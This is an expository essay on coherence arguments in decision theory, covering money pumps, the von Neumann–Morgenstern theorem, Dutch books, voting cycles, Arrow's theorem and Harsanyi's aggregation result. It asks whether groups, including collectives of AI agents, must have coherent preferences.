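# Does a collective of agents need coherent preferences? Money pumps, coherence theorems and AI agents

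## Preferences, utility and the first money pumps (1926–1955)

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable by an agent's own preferences, that leaves the agent with less than it had at the start. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that rational preferences must obey certain rules, above all that they must not be circular. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. Starting with tea, they could pay a little to swap it for cocoa, then pay again to swap the cocoa for coffee and the coffee for tea. They would end up with the tea they started with and less money.

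In one person this looks like a plain mistake. It is less clear whether a committee, a market or a group of AI systems that does the same is also making a mistake, since a group that decides by vote can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. The answer depends on what the arguments against circular preferences assume. Those arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its aims and beliefs. The main pieces were in place by 1955.

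### What a ranking has to satisfy

A preference, in the sense used here, is a ranking of two options that shows in choice. It is always comparative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on the subject: "good" and "desired" evaluate one thing, whereas a preference evaluates one thing against another. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B. A ~ B means that the agent is indifferent, so that the two options are exactly level. "At least as good as" covers both cases. Three conditions on such rankings come up again and again:

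- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A diner who likes soup at least as much as salad, and salad at least as much as pasta, likes soup at least as much as pasta.
- Acyclicity: no strict preferences run in a circle, as in soup ≻ salad ≻ pasta ≻ soup.
- Completeness: for every pair of options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

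Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity. A diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to pasta, but is indifferent between soup and pasta, has no cycle of strict preferences. The diner's preferences still violate transitivity, because pasta is at least as good as soup and soup is at least as good as salad, but pasta is worse than salad.

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems. Someone who cannot rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo still has to pick one, and may toss a coin, but that does not show they are indifferent. A better test is to add $10 a year to the Lisbon salary. If they were indifferent before, they should now prefer Lisbon. If they still cannot say which they prefer, their preferences are incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers see nothing irrational in that, because they think rationality governs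 the judgements an agent has but does not require a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the gaps could be filled in without breaking any rule that rationality does impose, transitivity in particular.

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955) was an early attempt to defend coherence requirements explicitly. It called a ranking rational only if strict preference is transitive, indifference is transitive, and exactly one of "better", "worse" and "level" holds for each pair. The paper answered two objections. The first was that tastes change, so a person may prefer x to y on Monday and y to x on Tuesday. The three replied that x on Monday and x on Tuesday are different options, so these preferences do not form a circle. The second was that nobody can compare the Venus de Milo with *Don Giovanni*.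 They replied that the rule covers only the options in a given set, and incomparable things can be kept out of the set. This second reply is weak, because an agent who has to choose between the two cannot leave one of them out.

### From rankings to utilities

A ranking of outcomes is enough for choosing between certainties, but not when chance is involved. Davidson and colleagues illustrated this with Congressman Wright, who has introduced a bill for federal aid to schools with a clause that denies money to districts that practise racial discrimination. He most prefers passage of the full bill (a), then passage without the clause (b), then defeat (c). The bill is sure to pass without the clause but has only one chance in three with it. The ranking a ≻ b ≻ c doesn't determine which version he should choose.

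If b lies exactly halfway between a and c, we can score a, b and c as 2, 1 and 0. Pressing for the full bill is then worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3, so he should take the weakened bill, which is worth 1 for certain. He should gamble only if the gap between a and b is more than twice the gap between b and c.

Economists known as ordinalists had argued for giving up numerical utility altogether. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey with a way to find the numbers. He pointed out in 1926 that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more than how the agent ranks the outcomes. Suppose we offer Wright a lottery between a and c, and vary the chance of a until he is indifferent between the lottery and b for sure. If that happens at 1/2, b is halfway between a and c in utility, and if it takes a chance of 9/10, b is nearly as good as a.

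The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when a utility function describes them. It is now usually stated with four axioms. In these axioms, X, Y and Z are lotteries over a finite number of outcomes, and pX + (1−p)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

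1. Completeness, as above, for all lotteries.
2. Transitivity, as above, for all lotteries.
3. Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p above 0 and below 1. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris also prefers a 30% chance of Rome to a 30% chance of Paris, provided the other 70% brings the same thing either way.
4. Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y. No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

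Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility:

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes of X, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. X is at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

The proof builds u in much the way Wright's lottery suggests. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and 1−p of the worst. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that this p exists. Independence then allows one to replace each outcome in any lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery. If Wright values b at 1/2, for example, an even chance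 of b or c is equivalent to a 1/4 chance of a and a 3/4 chance of c. Every lottery therefore reduces to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery where it is larger.

The numbers are unique up to scale and zero point. If u describes an agent, so does v(o) = k·u(o) + m for any positive k and any m, and no other function does. Wright's 2, 1 and 0 could as well be 30, 20 and 10. Davidson and colleagues compared this to longitude, which geographers measure from Greenwich but could have measured from Palomar. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that a is "twice as good" as b, but one difference in utility can be twice another. They also cautioned, in a point that matters for groups, that measuring one person's preferences this way does not commit anyone to the view that different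 people's preferences can be compared in size.

The theorem involves no losses, trades or exploiter, and it doesn't show why an agent should satisfy the axioms. It also doesn't imply that an agent who satisfies them calculates utilities, because the utility function only describes the agent's choices.

The axioms therefore need a defence of their own. Davidson and colleagues used a list of eight conditions to the same effect, and saw that some of them were open to doubt. Continuity excludes anyone for whom being eaten by a tiger is infinitely worse than missing out on a large sum of money. Under independence, a lottery can never be better than both of its prizes. This excludes Mr. A., who would rather pay for dinner than let his friend pay, but would much rather toss a coin for the bill than do either, and it is hard to see what is wrong with his preferences.

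### Three swaps and an empty pocket

The case looked stronger for circular preferences. Davidson and colleagues imagined a cynical department head offering a Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (a), associate professor at $5,500 (b) or assistant professor at $6,000 (c). Each of his preferences is sensible on its own. He prefers a to b because the extra prestige outweighs the small difference in salary, and b to c for the same reason, but he prefers c to a because the larger difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank.

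Their main objection was that a rational choice picks an option to which the agent prefers no other, and Mr. S. has no such option. Whichever job he takes, he would rather have another. They then added the pump, crediting the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The department head sees that Mr. S. prefers b to c and lets him have b for $25. For another $25 he lets him have a. Since Mr. S. prefers c to a, the head can then charge him again to switch to c. The name "money pump" goes back to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

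In general form, the agent has A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, starts with A, and pays $1 for each swap.

| Swap | Why the agent accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C ≻ A | $1 |
| C for B | B ≻ C | $2 |
| B for A | A ≻ B | $3 |

It now holds A again and has $3 less. Nothing stops the seller from starting over.

Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an agent cannot escape the pump by refusing to pay for anything, because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin and so will pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. The dollar stands for that amount. The pump also requires that the agent's preferences stay fixed during the trading and that the agent take each offer as it comes. An agent who foresees the whole series may refuse some of the swaps, so Gustafsson does not find this simple version convincing. He holds that a proper money-pump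 argument has to work against agents who know in advance every trade they will face, because otherwise the loss may show only that the seller knew more.

Davidson and colleagues used a version of the money pump without payments to defend transitive indifference. An agent faces a long row of options and cannot tell any two neighbours apart, though the first option is clearly better than the last. If the agent really considers neighbours equal in value, it will swap the first for the second, the second for the third, and so on, until it ends up with the clearly worse last option.

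They also tried to extend the argument from plain rankings to lotteries, where it runs into trouble. Suppose a person prefers a to b, b to c, and c to d. They value b exactly as much as an even chance of a or c, and c exactly as much as an even chance of b or d. If a has utility 1 and d has utility 0, these two judgements give b a utility of 2/3. But the person also says that b is worth exactly as much as a 3/5 chance of a, and otherwise d. A gamble with a 5/8 chance of a, and otherwise d, is then better than b according to the last judgement, since 5/8 is more than 3/5, but worse than b according to the first two, since 5/8 is less than 2/3. The person cannot choose rationally between b and the gamble, and a seller could charge them for switching back and forth.

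Davidson and colleagues seem to have been wrong to think it "fairly obvious" that one could build such an example against any preferences that break their conditions. Deriving 2/3 from the two halfway judgements already assumes independence. And a person whose ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive always has a top option in any finite set, whether or not the ranking respects independence. Mr. A., for example, has no trouble choosing to toss the coin. So the argument from impossible choices and the three-swap pump work only against cyclic preferences. Ruling out cycles does not establish transitivity, and independence, continuity and completeness each need their own argument. Gustafsson tries to supply a pump for every axiom but admits that he has only something close to one for continuity.

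### Sure losses from beliefs

A related argument about beliefs also goes back to Ramsey and to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* names it after both. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable by the bettor's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth $60 to this person, and so is a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry. They buy both for $120. Exactly one ticket pays, so they get back $100 and lose $20 whether or not it rains.

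People whose confidence adds up to less than 100% can also be made to lose money, because bettors can sell bets as well as buy them. Hájek's definition of a Dutch book allows for both. Someone who is 40% confident in each outcome will sell the two tickets for a total of $80 and then have to pay out $100. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) explains that the same reasoning works against any set of degrees of belief that violates the rules of probability.

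This result constrains only beliefs, although it does involve losses, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not. Someone with coherent probabilities can still prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. The statistician Buehler (1976) came closer to a constraint on preferences in *Coherent Preferences*. He called a set of preferences incoherent if reversing some of them would make the agent better off by a uniform amount, as when someone on the losing side of every bet changes places with the bookmaker. He showed that preferences without this defect fit some probability measure. This theorem also yields probabilities, and it has to take utilities as given because it measures gains in units of utility.

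### The three steps of a coherence argument

Coherent, in what follows, means satisfying all the conditions that make an agent representable as an expected-utility maximiser. A coherence argument tries to show that capable agents will be coherent, and it has three steps:

1. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when a utility function describes them.
2. An agent that breaks an axiom will accept some series of trades that adds up to a sure loss.
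3. Capable agents avoid sure losses.

Of these claims, only the one about utility functions is a theorem, though people often group them all under that name. Dutch book arguments have a similar structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides them into a premise that links degrees of belief to acceptable bets, a theorem about sure loss, the observation that anyone who violates the laws of probability can therefore be exploited, and the conclusion that one ought to obey those laws.

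The claim that violating the axioms permits a loss has to be proved separately for each axiom, and each proof makes assumptions about which trades are offered and how the agent decides whether to accept them. The claim that capable agents avoid sure losses also needs care, because an agent can be open to a loss without suffering one. Mr. S. would have kept his money if the department head had been honest. An agent might also avoid losses without changing its preferences, for instance by remembering what it has already turned down. Philosophers mostly want to establish what is rational, but those who later applied the argument to AI wanted to predict how advanced systems will behave, and that prediction depends a good deal on whether an agent would avoid losses by changing its preferences or in some other way.

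The axioms do not specify who the agent is. Davidson and his two colleagues noted that their conditions also hold for mountains ranked by height. They suggested that a preference in practice might be a lasting disposition of individuals "(or firms, families, countries)", with particular choices only evidence of it. Mr. S. has the preferences, makes the swaps and pays the $25 himself, but in a firm or a country different people may do each of these things. Davidson and his colleagues left that problem for a later part of their series, in which they meant to look for principles that would determine a group's ranking from its members' preferences.

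## Groups of coherent people: voting cycles and summed utilities (1951–1995)

Ana, Ben and Cleo sit on a committee that has to choose between three options. Each has a complete and transitive ranking:

- Ana: A ≻ B ≻ C
- Ben: B ≻ C ≻ A
- Cleo: C ≻ A ≻ B

They vote on two options at a time, and the majority wins. A beats B because Ana and Cleo prefer it, and B beats C because Ana and Ben prefer it. If the committee's preferences were transitive, A would have to beat C, but Ben and Cleo prefer C. So the committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, though no member has circular preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the Marquis de Condorcet discovered this "paradox of voting" in 1785.

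### Pumping the committee

Suppose the committee holds A and a seller charges $3 for each swap, which the members split equally. As before, the fee is too small to change anyone's mind.

| Offer | In favour | Against | Each member has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | Ben, Cleo | Ana | $1 |
| C for B | Ana, Ben | Cleo | $2 |
| B for A | Ana, Cleo | Ben | $3 |

The committee holds A again and is $9 poorer, a loss of $3 for each member. Every member voted yes twice and no once. If the seller had asked them at the start to pay $3 each to keep A, all three would have refused. Mr. S., in the case of the three jobs, could have stopped his losses by revising one of his preferences, but none of the committee's members has a preference that needs revising.

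A unanimity committee, which changes its position only if no member objects, makes none of the swaps. Ana vetoes trading A for C, Cleo vetoes C for B, and Ben vetoes B for A. The reverse swaps fail too, because two members object to each. No seller can money-pump a unanimity committee whose members have transitive preferences. Each change that passes leaves every member at least as well off by their own ranking, and so does any series of such changes. The committee therefore can't end up with the option it started with and less money.

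The price is that the committee gets stuck. If it starts with C, it keeps C, although two of its three members would rather have B. It moves only for a change to which nobody objects, typically a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one member better off and none worse off. (Side payments or contracts between the members could free it in some cases.)

Voters under majority rule can also protect themselves by thinking ahead. Ariel Rubinstein's *Stability of Decision Systems* (1980) describes a voter who rejects a change they would like because another majority might then move the group to something they like less than the starting point. Cleo faces this risk when the seller offers C for A. She prefers C, but once the committee has C, Ana and Ben will vote to move to B, which she likes least. So she votes no and the swap fails. For the same reason, Ben votes no at C and Ana votes no at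 B, so the committee keeps whichever option it starts with. The pump therefore needs both a majority cycle and members who judge each swap on its own.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example might show only that majority rule is a bad procedure. Later writers, among them Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) and the economist Duncan Black, took particular voting methods and studied their properties. The economist Kenneth Arrow went the other way in 1951, while still a graduate student. He listed the properties that one might want and asked which procedures have them. In their modern form there are five:

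- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of members' rankings. There are 13 ways to rank three options, counting ties, so for three members it has to handle 13³ = 2,197 combinations.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want.
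- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the members rank x against y. (This has nothing to do with the independence axiom for lotteries.)

Arrow proved that no procedure has all five properties when there are more than two options. Majority rule lacks only social ordering. Scoring methods lack independence instead. The Borda count, for example, gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last. In the committee above, A, B and C tie with 3 points each. Now suppose the rankings change to B ≻ A ≻ C for Ana, C ≻ A ≻ B for Ben and B ≻ C ≻ A for Cleo. Ana still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. But A now has 2 points and C has 3, so the group has gone from a tie between them to preferring C.

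A standard proof also uses Condorcet's cycle. A set of members is decisive if the group prefers x to y whenever all of them do. By weak Pareto, the whole membership is decisive. Suppose we split any decisive set of two or more people into two parts. The first part has Ana's ranking, the second has Ben's, and everybody outside the set has Cleo's. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group does too. The next step depends on how the group ranks A and C.

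- If the group prefers A to C, it sides with the first part against everyone else.
- If not, C is at least as good as A. Since B ≻ C, transitivity gives B ≻ A, and there the group sides with the second part against everyone else.

Either way, a smaller set has prevailed over everyone else on one pair. Applying Pareto, independence and transitivity again shows that the smaller set prevails on every pair, so it is decisive too. Repeated splitting leaves a decisive set of one person, a dictator.

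### Why should a group have an ordering at all?

Arrow at first treated the ordering requirement as part of what it means for a group to choose rationally. Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, objected that this applies a standard for individuals to something that isn't an individual. He held that voting and the market both rest on "the philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day*). *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of the book he later wrote with Gordon Tullock, argues that the individual participant is the only real decision-maker, and that it makes little sense to ask for rational group decisions unless one thinks of the group as a kind of organism. On this view, the committee's cycle is a result of three people wanting different things, not an inconsistency.

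In the second edition of his book, in 1963, Arrow gave another reason for transitivity, arguing that it ensures a group's final choice does not depend on the path taken to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Charles Plott (1973) with working out this idea. Suppose a group divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each set and then chooses among the winners. If our committee first considers {A, B} and {B, C}, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final. If it first considers {A, C} and {B, C}, the winners are C and B, and B wins the final, so whoever divides the options can decide the result.

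This second reason holds up better against Buchanan's objection than the first does. Ana, Ben and Cleo paid the $9 themselves, so the pump works even if the committee has no mind or welfare of its own. In *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly observes that people usually direct arguments from exploitation at a single person, but that these arguments seem to apply just as well to any group of agents. Buchanan could accept all of this and say that the members, not the committee, have reason to adopt a procedure that outsiders cannot exploit.

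Avoiding money pumps is also a much weaker requirement than Arrow's. The unanimity committee, for example, does not produce a complete and transitive ranking, but its procedure doesn't let anyone drain the members' money. This raises the question of how much freedom a group has in choosing a procedure if it only has to avoid being money-pumped.

### When the group only has to avoid cycles

Suppose we require the group's strict preferences to be transitive, but not its indifference. Plott showed that this is enough for path independence. This weaker requirement also blocks the proof of Arrow's theorem at the point where C might only tie with A, because B ≻ C and C ~ A no longer imply B ≻ A. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that some procedures then satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions.

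The philosopher Allan Gibbard found in the same year that every one of these procedures is a "liberum veto oligarchy", though he published the result only much later, in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014). A unique set of members, the oligarchs, get their way whenever they all agree, and the group is indifferent whenever they disagree. The name refers to the old Polish parliament, where a single deputy could block a bill. The oligarchs can range from a single dictator to the whole group, as in a committee that requires unanimity.

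Gibbard thought this as embarrassing as Arrow's result. Whether it is depends on who the oligarchs are and what "indifferent" means. Let A+ be option A with an extra $1 for each member. Everyone prefers A+ to A, but the members disagree about A+ and B, and about B and A. In Gibbard's terms, the group prefers A+ to A but is indifferent between A+ and B and between B and A. If it treated options it was indifferent between as interchangeable, a seller could move it from A+ to B and then from B to A, leaving each member $1 poorer. A committee that requires unanimity wouldn't make the first trade, because Ana would veto it. Strictly speaking, the committee's preferences are incomplete, like those of the job-seeker choosing between Lisbon and Oslo, and Arrow's condition of social ordering rules out incomplete preferences.

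A still weaker requirement is acyclicity, which is all that the three-swap pump supports. Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, explain that acyclicity is appealing because it guarantees something to choose from every subset when the number of options is finite. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) calls it a more suitable rationality condition for groups than transitivity.

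But vetoes arise here too. The best-known result is in Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein's *General possibility theorems for group decisions* (1972). As Ferejohn and Grether state it in *Some new impossibility theorems* (1977), the theorem assumes that the group's preferences are acyclic for every combination of members' rankings and that the procedure satisfies the Pareto condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if the group is indifferent between x and y, and one member moves towards x while nobody moves the other way, the group now prefers x. Under these assumptions, at least one member is a vetoer, meaning that whenever that person strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x at least as high as y.

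Positive responsiveness is quite a demanding assumption. In a three-member committee that requires unanimity, one member changing sides doesn't break a deadlock, so the theorem doesn't cover the committee, even though every member has a veto. Without the assumption, some groups can avoid both cycles and vetoes. For example, if a group of four changes position only when at least three members agree, no single member has a veto, and the group can't cycle among three options. A cycle would take three swaps with at least three votes each, or nine votes in total. But each member can support at most two of the swaps, because anyone with a transitive ranking who supports two must oppose the third, so the four members can supply at most eight votes.

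A fourth option removes the protection. If the members rank the options A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ B and D ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three votes to one, so the seller can exploit the group again. By the same count, if n members require n − 1 votes, cycles become possible once there are n options.

Blair and Pollak proved the general result in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (1982). They kept acyclicity, unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto, but dropped positive responsiveness. When there are more options than members, some member must be able to veto a minimum number of pairwise decisions, which depends on how many options and members there are. Blau and Deb reached a related conclusion for procedures that treat all options alike and never rank an option lower because someone has come to like it more. If members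 are never indifferent, vetoes characterise these procedures.

A vetoer has less power than a dictator, since a vetoer can block changes but can't impose them. Still, a group with many options that wants to rule out every possible cycle ends up giving someone a veto.

### An agenda that leads anywhere

Voting cycles often don't arise when the options lie on a single scale. If a committee only has to set the size of a budget, and each member prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, then the median member's ideal beats every other amount in a majority vote.

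McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered options that are points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as combinations of spending on roads and on schools. Each member prefers options closer to their own ideal point. The members vote on two options at a time, each for the one they prefer, and the majority wins. The lecture slides *Multidimensional Spatial Voting* summarize the result as follows: either there is an option that no majority would vote to replace, or the whole space is in one voting cycle. Options that no majority would replace are rare in such spaces, because the members' ideal points have to balance around them almost exactly.

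Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo now have new preferences. Their ideal budgets, in millions for roads and for schools, are (10, 10), (14, 10) and (10, 14). The committee starts with (11, 11), a sensible compromise, and a chair who knows their preferences proposes one amendment after another. The table gives the distance of each budget from each member's ideal, and each member prefers a smaller distance.

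| Budget (roads, schools) | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 11) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | starting point |
| (12.9, 12.9) | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | Ben, Cleo |
| (12.9, 7.2) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.4 | Ana, Ben |
| (16.7, 11) | 6.8 | 2.9 | 7.3 | Ben, Cleo |
| (3.4, 11) | 6.7 | 10.6 | 7.2 | Ana, Cleo |

After four votes the committee has a budget with $3.4 million for roads, though nobody wanted less than $10 million. All three members are much worse off than at the start. This can happen because each amendment makes two members slightly better off and can make the third much worse off, and the third is a different person from one vote to the next. If the chair now offers to restore the first budget for a fee, everyone will gladly pay, and the cycle can start again.

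The result also holds when preferences aren't measured by distance. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) assumed only that members have continuous utility functions and that no two members' preferences coincide locally. A series of majority votes can then lead from almost any point to almost any other, including points that, like the last budget in the table, are worse for everyone than some alternative.

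Real committees may not wander off like this, because the chair in the example has exact information and complete control over the proposals, and the members never look ahead. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, accept that a single agent in control of the agenda can almost always get the outcome it wants. But they find that it is much easier to lead a vote towards the centre of the members' ideal points than away from it, so they expect plausible agendas to end up somewhere central. This is less reassuring when the agenda is set by an opponent who can work out which proposals lead to the outcome it wants.

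### Adding up utilities

Arrow's procedures use only rankings, so they can't take into account that Ana is nearly indifferent between two options while Ben cares a great deal. Arrow left this information out deliberately, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the members' preferences cover lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes, a coherent group has to add their utilities.

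Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, combined two requirements. Every member, and the group too, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with everyone agreeing on the probabilities. And the group respects unanimity: it is indifferent between two lotteries if all the members are, and prefers one if some member does and no other member disagrees. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

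U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

with a positive weight for each member. (As with any such function, adding a constant makes no difference.)

If two lotteries give each member the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on its members' expected utilities. When two lotteries are mixed in any proportion, each member's expected utility for the mixture is the average of their expected utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by that proportion. The same is true of the group, since it also maximises expected utility. A function that preserves averages like this has to be a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights are positive because the group respects unanimous strict preferences.

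Suppose a couple, Dana and Emil, are choosing a holiday. Dana loves the sea, Emil loves the mountains, and neither thinks much of a city break. They also consider tossing a coin to choose between the sea and the mountains.

| Option | Dana | Emil | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mountains | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| City | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Coin toss: sea or mountains | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both of them prefer the coin toss (0.5) to the city (0.4), so no choice of weights can put the city first, even though it looks like a fair compromise. If Dana's utility counts double, for instance, the sea scores 2, the coin toss 1.5, the city 1.2 and the mountains 1.

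If the couple insists on equality, they might score each outcome by multiplying their utilities instead of adding them. The city then gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while the sea and the mountains each get 0, so the coin toss has an expected score of 0. The couple would choose the city although both would rather toss the coin. They could avoid this by multiplying their expected utilities, which gives the coin toss 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But this ranks the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, which the independence axiom forbids. Any formula other than a weighted sum has one of these two problems.

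A group of this kind can't be money-pumped through a cycle, because it has a utility function. Suppose each member of the first committee gives their favourite a utility of 1 and their last choice 0. For their middle choices, Ana gives B 0.9, Ben gives C 0.5 and Cleo gives A 0.5. With equal weights, A scores 1.5, B scores 1.9 and C scores 1.5. The committee therefore prefers B and won't pay to swap it for A or C, even though a majority prefers A to B.

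Arrow's theorem still holds, but Harsanyi's group violates one of the theorem's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives. If Ana came to value B at 0.1, B would score 1.1 and fall below A. She would still rank the options A ≻ B ≻ C, and nobody else's utilities would have changed. So the group's ranking of A and B depends on more than how its members rank them, which the condition rules out.

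The theorem proves that the weights exist but doesn't fix their values. Since each person's utility scale is arbitrary, "equal weights" means nothing until someone decides how Dana's scale compares with Emil's. Harsanyi thought that how much we know about the people involved determines whether this decision has an objective basis or rests on value judgements. There was also a dispute about what the theorem has to do with morality. Sen doubted that utilities which only represent choices among lotteries measure anyone's welfare. The chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* puts "weighted utilitarian" in quotation marks when it describes the rules. We can set this dispute aside here, because a group can be coherent without being moral.

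### The coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that adding up utilities leaves out fairness. Segal illustrates this in *Randomization and Fairness* with two patients who need the same kidney. If getting it is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0, giving the kidney to either patient scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. According to Harsanyi's theorem, a group that is indifferent between the patients should not prefer the toss to simply choosing one of them. Diamond thought the toss was obviously better because it gives both patients what he called a "fair shake".

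If Diamond is right, a group should violate the independence axiom even when every member satisfies it. Mr. A. violated it in the same way over the dinner bill, but the case for tossing a coin is stronger when a kidney is at stake.

In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) still treated the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, as absolutely compelling for serious policy decisions. However the coin lands, after all, one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't, and the group regards that result as no better than giving the kidney away without a toss. Preferring the toss can also lead to a money pump. Suppose a hospital would pay $1 to toss a coin rather than give the kidney to the first patient. If the first patient wins the toss and the hospital's preferences are still the same, it will pay another $1 to toss again, and so on for as long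 as the first patient keeps winning.

The natural reply is that the hospital has already been fair. Giving the kidney to someone who has won a toss isn't the same outcome as giving it to them outright, so the hospital has no reason to toss again. *Fairness and risk attitudes* partly accepts this reply but points out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes, and whether this can be done without contradiction. One difficulty is that if the patients care only about who gets the kidney, both are indifferent to whether the recipient won it by a toss or was simply given it. A hospital that prefers the toss can now satisfy the axioms, but it has a preference where both patients are indifferent, so it no longer respects unanimity in Harsanyi's sense.

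The same article explores another solution, in which the patients themselves depart from expected utility. Suppose each of them values a half chance of the kidney at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The coin toss then scores 1.2, against 1 for giving the kidney to either patient. The hospital can still add up its patients' utilities and prefer the toss, but neither it nor its patients maximise expected utility any more.

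I don't think Diamond's example refutes the theorem, and Harsanyi's reply doesn't show that every group should satisfy its assumptions.

 The dispute is about whether a group should satisfy independence merely because its members do.

### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. This is reasonable for coin tosses but not for most of what committees argue about. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown in 1954 how to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. So one can ask whether a group of such agents can itself be such an agent, with beliefs drawn from its members' beliefs and values drawn from their values.

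In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that a group can't make Bayesian decisions, except in a trivial way. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief that all its members share, and that it never chooses an option when every member prefers another. Under these assumptions, the group must copy the beliefs of one member.

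An example that Qu credits to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose that Dana and Emil fall out over the holiday and consider fighting a duel. Winning is worth 1 to each of them, losing −2, and not fighting 0. Each is 80% sure of winning, so each expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 and wants to fight. But one of them will win and the other will lose, so a group that gives them equal weight expects 1 − 2 = −1 whatever it believes about who will win. It would have to reject the duel even though both of its members want it.

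The group can still approve the duel if it weights the two people's utilities unequally. If it adopts Dana's beliefs, her expected utility is 0.4 and Emil's is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.4, so the group approves only if Dana counts more than 3.5 times as much as Emil. If the utility of losing is −3.9 instead of −2, each person still expects 0.8 − 0.78 = 0.02 and still wants to fight. But the group then has to share Dana's beliefs almost exactly and count her utility more than 146 times as much as Emil's, or do the same for Emil. As the utility of losing approaches −4, the other person's relative weight must approach zero.

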